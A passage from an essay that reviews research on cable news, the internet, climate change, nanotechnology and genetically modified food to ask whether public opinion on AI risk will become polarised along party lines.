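Martin and Yurukoglu also found that almost 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classed as lacking Fox had it. Better data reduced the estimated effect in 2000 to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

To study polarisation itself, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which people prefer channels close to their own views and gradually adopt the views of the channels they watch. They simulated 10,000 viewers over ten years of cable news and measured polarisation with an index that rises as people gather in separate camps. The index rose from 0.2791 to 0.2857, and the distribution of opinion developed two peaks. When they removed the preference for like-minded news, the index reached only 0.2816, opinion kept a single peak, and the whole audience moved to the right. In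 this model, slanted news mainly shifts opinion, and the shift becomes a division only when people also prefer news close to their own views.

Martin and Yurukoglu conclude that cable news can explain about two-thirds of the growth in polarisation among the American public. That fraction is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because the simulated rise of 0.0066 is larger than the 0.0042 per decade they measured in survey data, and the margin of error on the measured rise includes zero. It is safer to conclude that cable news could account for a small increase. For comparison, the polarisation index for House of Representatives members was 0.446.

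The model also implies that removing Fox would have cut the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.34 points in 2008. The second figure is less certain because it extrapolates from a few extra minutes of viewing to an average of about an hour a week.

Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox would have gained viewers by moving towards the centre, so seeking a larger audience does not explain its slant. Fees from cable companies supplied 64% of its revenue in 2015, and those companies may pay more for a distinctive channel. By the same reasoning, a feed whose revenue depends on attention will not necessarily favour extreme views about AI.

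Short experiments may also miss slow effects. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024) find in *From viewers to voters* that between 2000 and 2020 Fox News moved Americans' party identity, as well as their ideology, to the right. A 2023 experiment found that X's algorithm had no effect on party identity, but the experiment lasted only seven weeks.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla describe how they tested what happens when viewers change channels. They used data from internet-connected televisions to identify households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. They then offered a random group of viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN from 31 August to 25 September 2020, and used quizzes to check that they watched.

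About 800 people took part, 92% of them Republicans, and more than 300 were in the paid group, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Those in the paid group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week. Compared with the others, they were:

- 10 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot
- 11 points less likely to say that containing violent protesters mattered more than containing the coronavirus
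- 13 points less likely to expect many more shootings of police by Black Lives Matter activists if Biden won

Their feelings towards Trump cooled by about 3 degrees on a 100-degree scale. But they did not vote differently in November, and their party identity and attitudes to race, policing and climate change stayed the same.

Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the effect to what each network left out. CNN gave far more time to Covid-19, and Fox gave far more to protests, so each audience learned a different set of facts. Something similar could happen with AI if one person's feed covers layoffs and another's covers medical discoveries, even when every post is accurate.

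The experiment counts against the idea that committed partisans reject everything from a source they distrust. It also shows the limits of getting people to watch more varied news, because participants went back to Fox when the payments stopped. All of them had agreed beforehand to be paid to watch CNN, so less willing viewers might have resisted its coverage more.

### Internet use by age and by country

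Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew more among older Americans than among younger ones, who use the internet more. This suggests that the internet was not its main cause. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combined nine measures into an index, including hostility to the other party and voting for one party in every race. The index rose by 0.38 among Americans aged 75 and over and by 0.05 among those under 40. In 2012, about 80% of the younger group used social media, compared with fewer than 20% of the older group.

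The contrast was smaller in the version published that September, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*. Polarisation rose by 0.47 among people aged 65 and over and by 0.23 among those aged 18–39. Older people still polarised faster, and they also watch more cable news.

The comparison rules out only the simplest explanation. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that social media might have polarised the young while something else polarised the old. The young could also have influenced the old, for example by changing who got elected. A similar test for AI risk would measure whether the partisan gap has grown faster among younger adults, but most published polls break their answers down by party or by age, not both.

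*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by the same three economists, uses 149 surveys from 12 countries over four decades. In the United States, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, the largest rise among the 12 countries. The gap grew more slowly in five other countries and shrank in six, including Germany and Sweden, where internet use also spread.

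This is weaker evidence against blaming the internet than it looks. Hostility has trended upwards since 2000, the period in which most people came online, in every country studied except Britain and Germany. An abstract from January 2020, when the study covered nine countries, said the findings fitted partisan cable news better than the internet, but the final abstract drops that comparison. In the full data, hostility tended to rise faster where the number of private 24-hour news channels did, but the link was not statistically significant. Polarisation among politicians had a stronger and statistically significant link with hostility. That is consistent with the party-cue explanation, though 12 countries are too few to establish a cause.

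*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, however, finds that most studies link heavier use to more polarisation, including causal studies in established democracies. These results are compatible with Boxell and colleagues' work if digital media add to hostility but are not the main cause of a rise that began decades earlier.

### How climate change became a party issue

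In the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans in the United States told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. *The Politicization of Climate Change* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) analysed ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that the gap between liberals and conservatives on this question grew from under 20 percentage points to more than 40.

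The timing of the partisan split over climate change suggests that politicians caused it. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty in the autumn of 1997. National opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. In Pew's surveys on AI since 2023, the national average has similarly stayed flat while the two parties have moved in opposite directions.

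Merkley and Stecula (2018), in *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?*, examined more than 8,000 American news stories about climate change. Politicians appeared more often as the issue became prominent. Democrats' messages were more common than Republicans' and consistently favoured action, while Republicans' were more mixed. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the same researchers compared coverage with opinion over time and ran an experiment. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans became sceptical largely in reaction to what they heard from Democrats.

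If so, personalised media weren't needed to polarise opinion. Newspapers and television gave supporters of both parties much the same coverage, and the prominence of one party's leaders was enough to push the other party's voters away. Other researchers put more weight on campaigns backed by conservative think tanks and fossil-fuel money. The two explanations are hard to separate, because these campaigns target politicians as well as voters.

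People with opposing cultural values disagreed most about climate risk when they scored high on science literacy and numeracy. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) found this in a survey of 1,540 American adults, reported in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. They grouped respondents by whether they preferred hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility.

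Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found a similar pattern with education and political identity in a separate national survey, so the association seems robust in the United States. It is less consistent elsewhere. Across 64 countries, Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2021) found that right-wing ideology weakened the positive effect of education on climate beliefs in the most developed ones, but did not reverse it.

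Researchers disagree more about why the pattern occurs. Kahan argues that people use their skill to defend their group's position. Druckman and McGrath (2019) object that most of the evidence would look the same if people wanted the truth but trusted different sources, as Carla and Dev did in the earlier example. Knowledgeable people may also simply be more aware of what their party thinks.

### Nanotechnology and balanced information

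AI risk is a newer subject than climate change, so an experiment on an unfamiliar technology may be a better guide. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, 2009) asked Americans about engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, which most of them knew little about. One group got no information, and the other read a short, balanced account of possible benefits and risks.

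Among people given no information, about 61% on both sides of the cultural divide thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Reading the same account moved the two groups in opposite directions, to about 86% among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom and about 23% among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility.

The earlier formula for chatbots omits that possibility, since in it everyone moves towards the answer they hear. If views on AI risk changed as views on nanotechnology did in this experiment, a chatbot that gave everyone the same balanced answer could still polarise them.

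The nanotechnology result shows a danger worth testing for AI risk, but probably not the usual effect of balanced information. Nanotechnology spread into sunscreens, clothing and electronics without the predicted division, and Drummond and Fischhoff found little evidence of political or religious polarisation over it. Van der Linden (2016) criticises the theory behind that result as partly circular, because the questions that measure cultural values resemble the political attitudes those values are supposed to explain. In most of the chatbot experiments, people who met opposing arguments became less extreme.

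### Why genetically modified food stayed out of party politics

Democrats and Republicans had similar views on the health risks of genetically modified food. When Pew asked in 2016 whether it was worse for people's health than other food, 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said yes. Views were this similar even though the issue had many of the features of a partisan dispute. Large companies had money at stake, campaigners warned of disaster, and the public disagreed with the experts. In surveys Pew published in 2015, 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public called such food safe to eat.

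The table compares that result with those for climate change and AI. It uses the formula for the share of disagreement that party explains, and again assumes parties of equal size. The Gallup figures are rounded.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of global warming have begun (Gallup, 2008) | 75 | 40 | 35 | 13% |
| Climate change is a major threat (Pew, 2022) | 78 | 23 | 55 | 30% |
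| Modified food is worse for health (Pew, 2016) | 40 | 39 | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2026) | 56 | 49 | 7 | 0.5% |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, 2026) | 76 | 54 | 22 | 5% |

The media environment cannot easily explain the difference between food and climate, because Americans argued about both in the years of partisan cable channels and ranked feeds. Corporate interests and a gap between experts and the public cannot easily explain it either, because they were present in both cases.

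The biggest difference was in how the parties behaved. National leaders never made modified food a test of loyalty, and in 2016 Congress passed a labelling law with votes from both parties, which President Obama signed. Labelling food also burdens voters and industry much less than changing how a country produces its energy, and it doesn't reopen the long dispute over the size of government to the same extent. People on both sides also worried about modified food, since you can dislike the crops because they seem unnatural or because you distrust big business.

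Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Politicians may have ignored modified food because voters were not divided over it, rather than the other way round. Modified food also got much less attention than climate change, so cable channels and feeds had fewer chances to divide people over it.

### Which precedent AI risk resembles in 2026

Public opinion on AI still resembles opinion on genetically modified food more than today's opinion on climate change, because party affiliation explains little of the disagreement. But the politics look more like those of climate change around the time of the campaign for the 1997 Kyoto treaty, when a president took a clear position and the views of the parties' supporters began to diverge.

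Which earlier case is the better match probably depends on the risk. Subjects tied to older party disputes, such as data centres' environmental effects, are the most likely to polarise as climate change did. Fear of extinction has no such tie, but it has recently risen only among liberals, and concern about climate change went through a similar phase. In the decade before Pew's 2022 survey, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat rose by about 20 points, while the Republican share hardly changed.

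The comparison with climate change fails in at least two ways. Climate scientists broadly agreed on the central facts, so each party could accept their position or reject it. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so there is no single expert position for the parties to divide over. Republican leaders are also split over AI, so their supporters have no single party position to follow.

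Genetically modified food is a poor guide for a different reason. The crops changed slowly and most shoppers never noticed them, whereas AI is in the news every week, with new incidents, job losses and construction plans for politicians to argue over. This may make it much harder to keep AI out of party politics.

The comparison with cable news is weakest for chatbots. Fox viewers had to change channels to hear the other side, and they had to be paid to do it. A chatbot user can ask for an objection, and sometimes gets one without asking. But Fox viewers are not trying to judge the safety of a Fox product, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether its maker's next model is dangerous gets the answer from a system trained by that same company.
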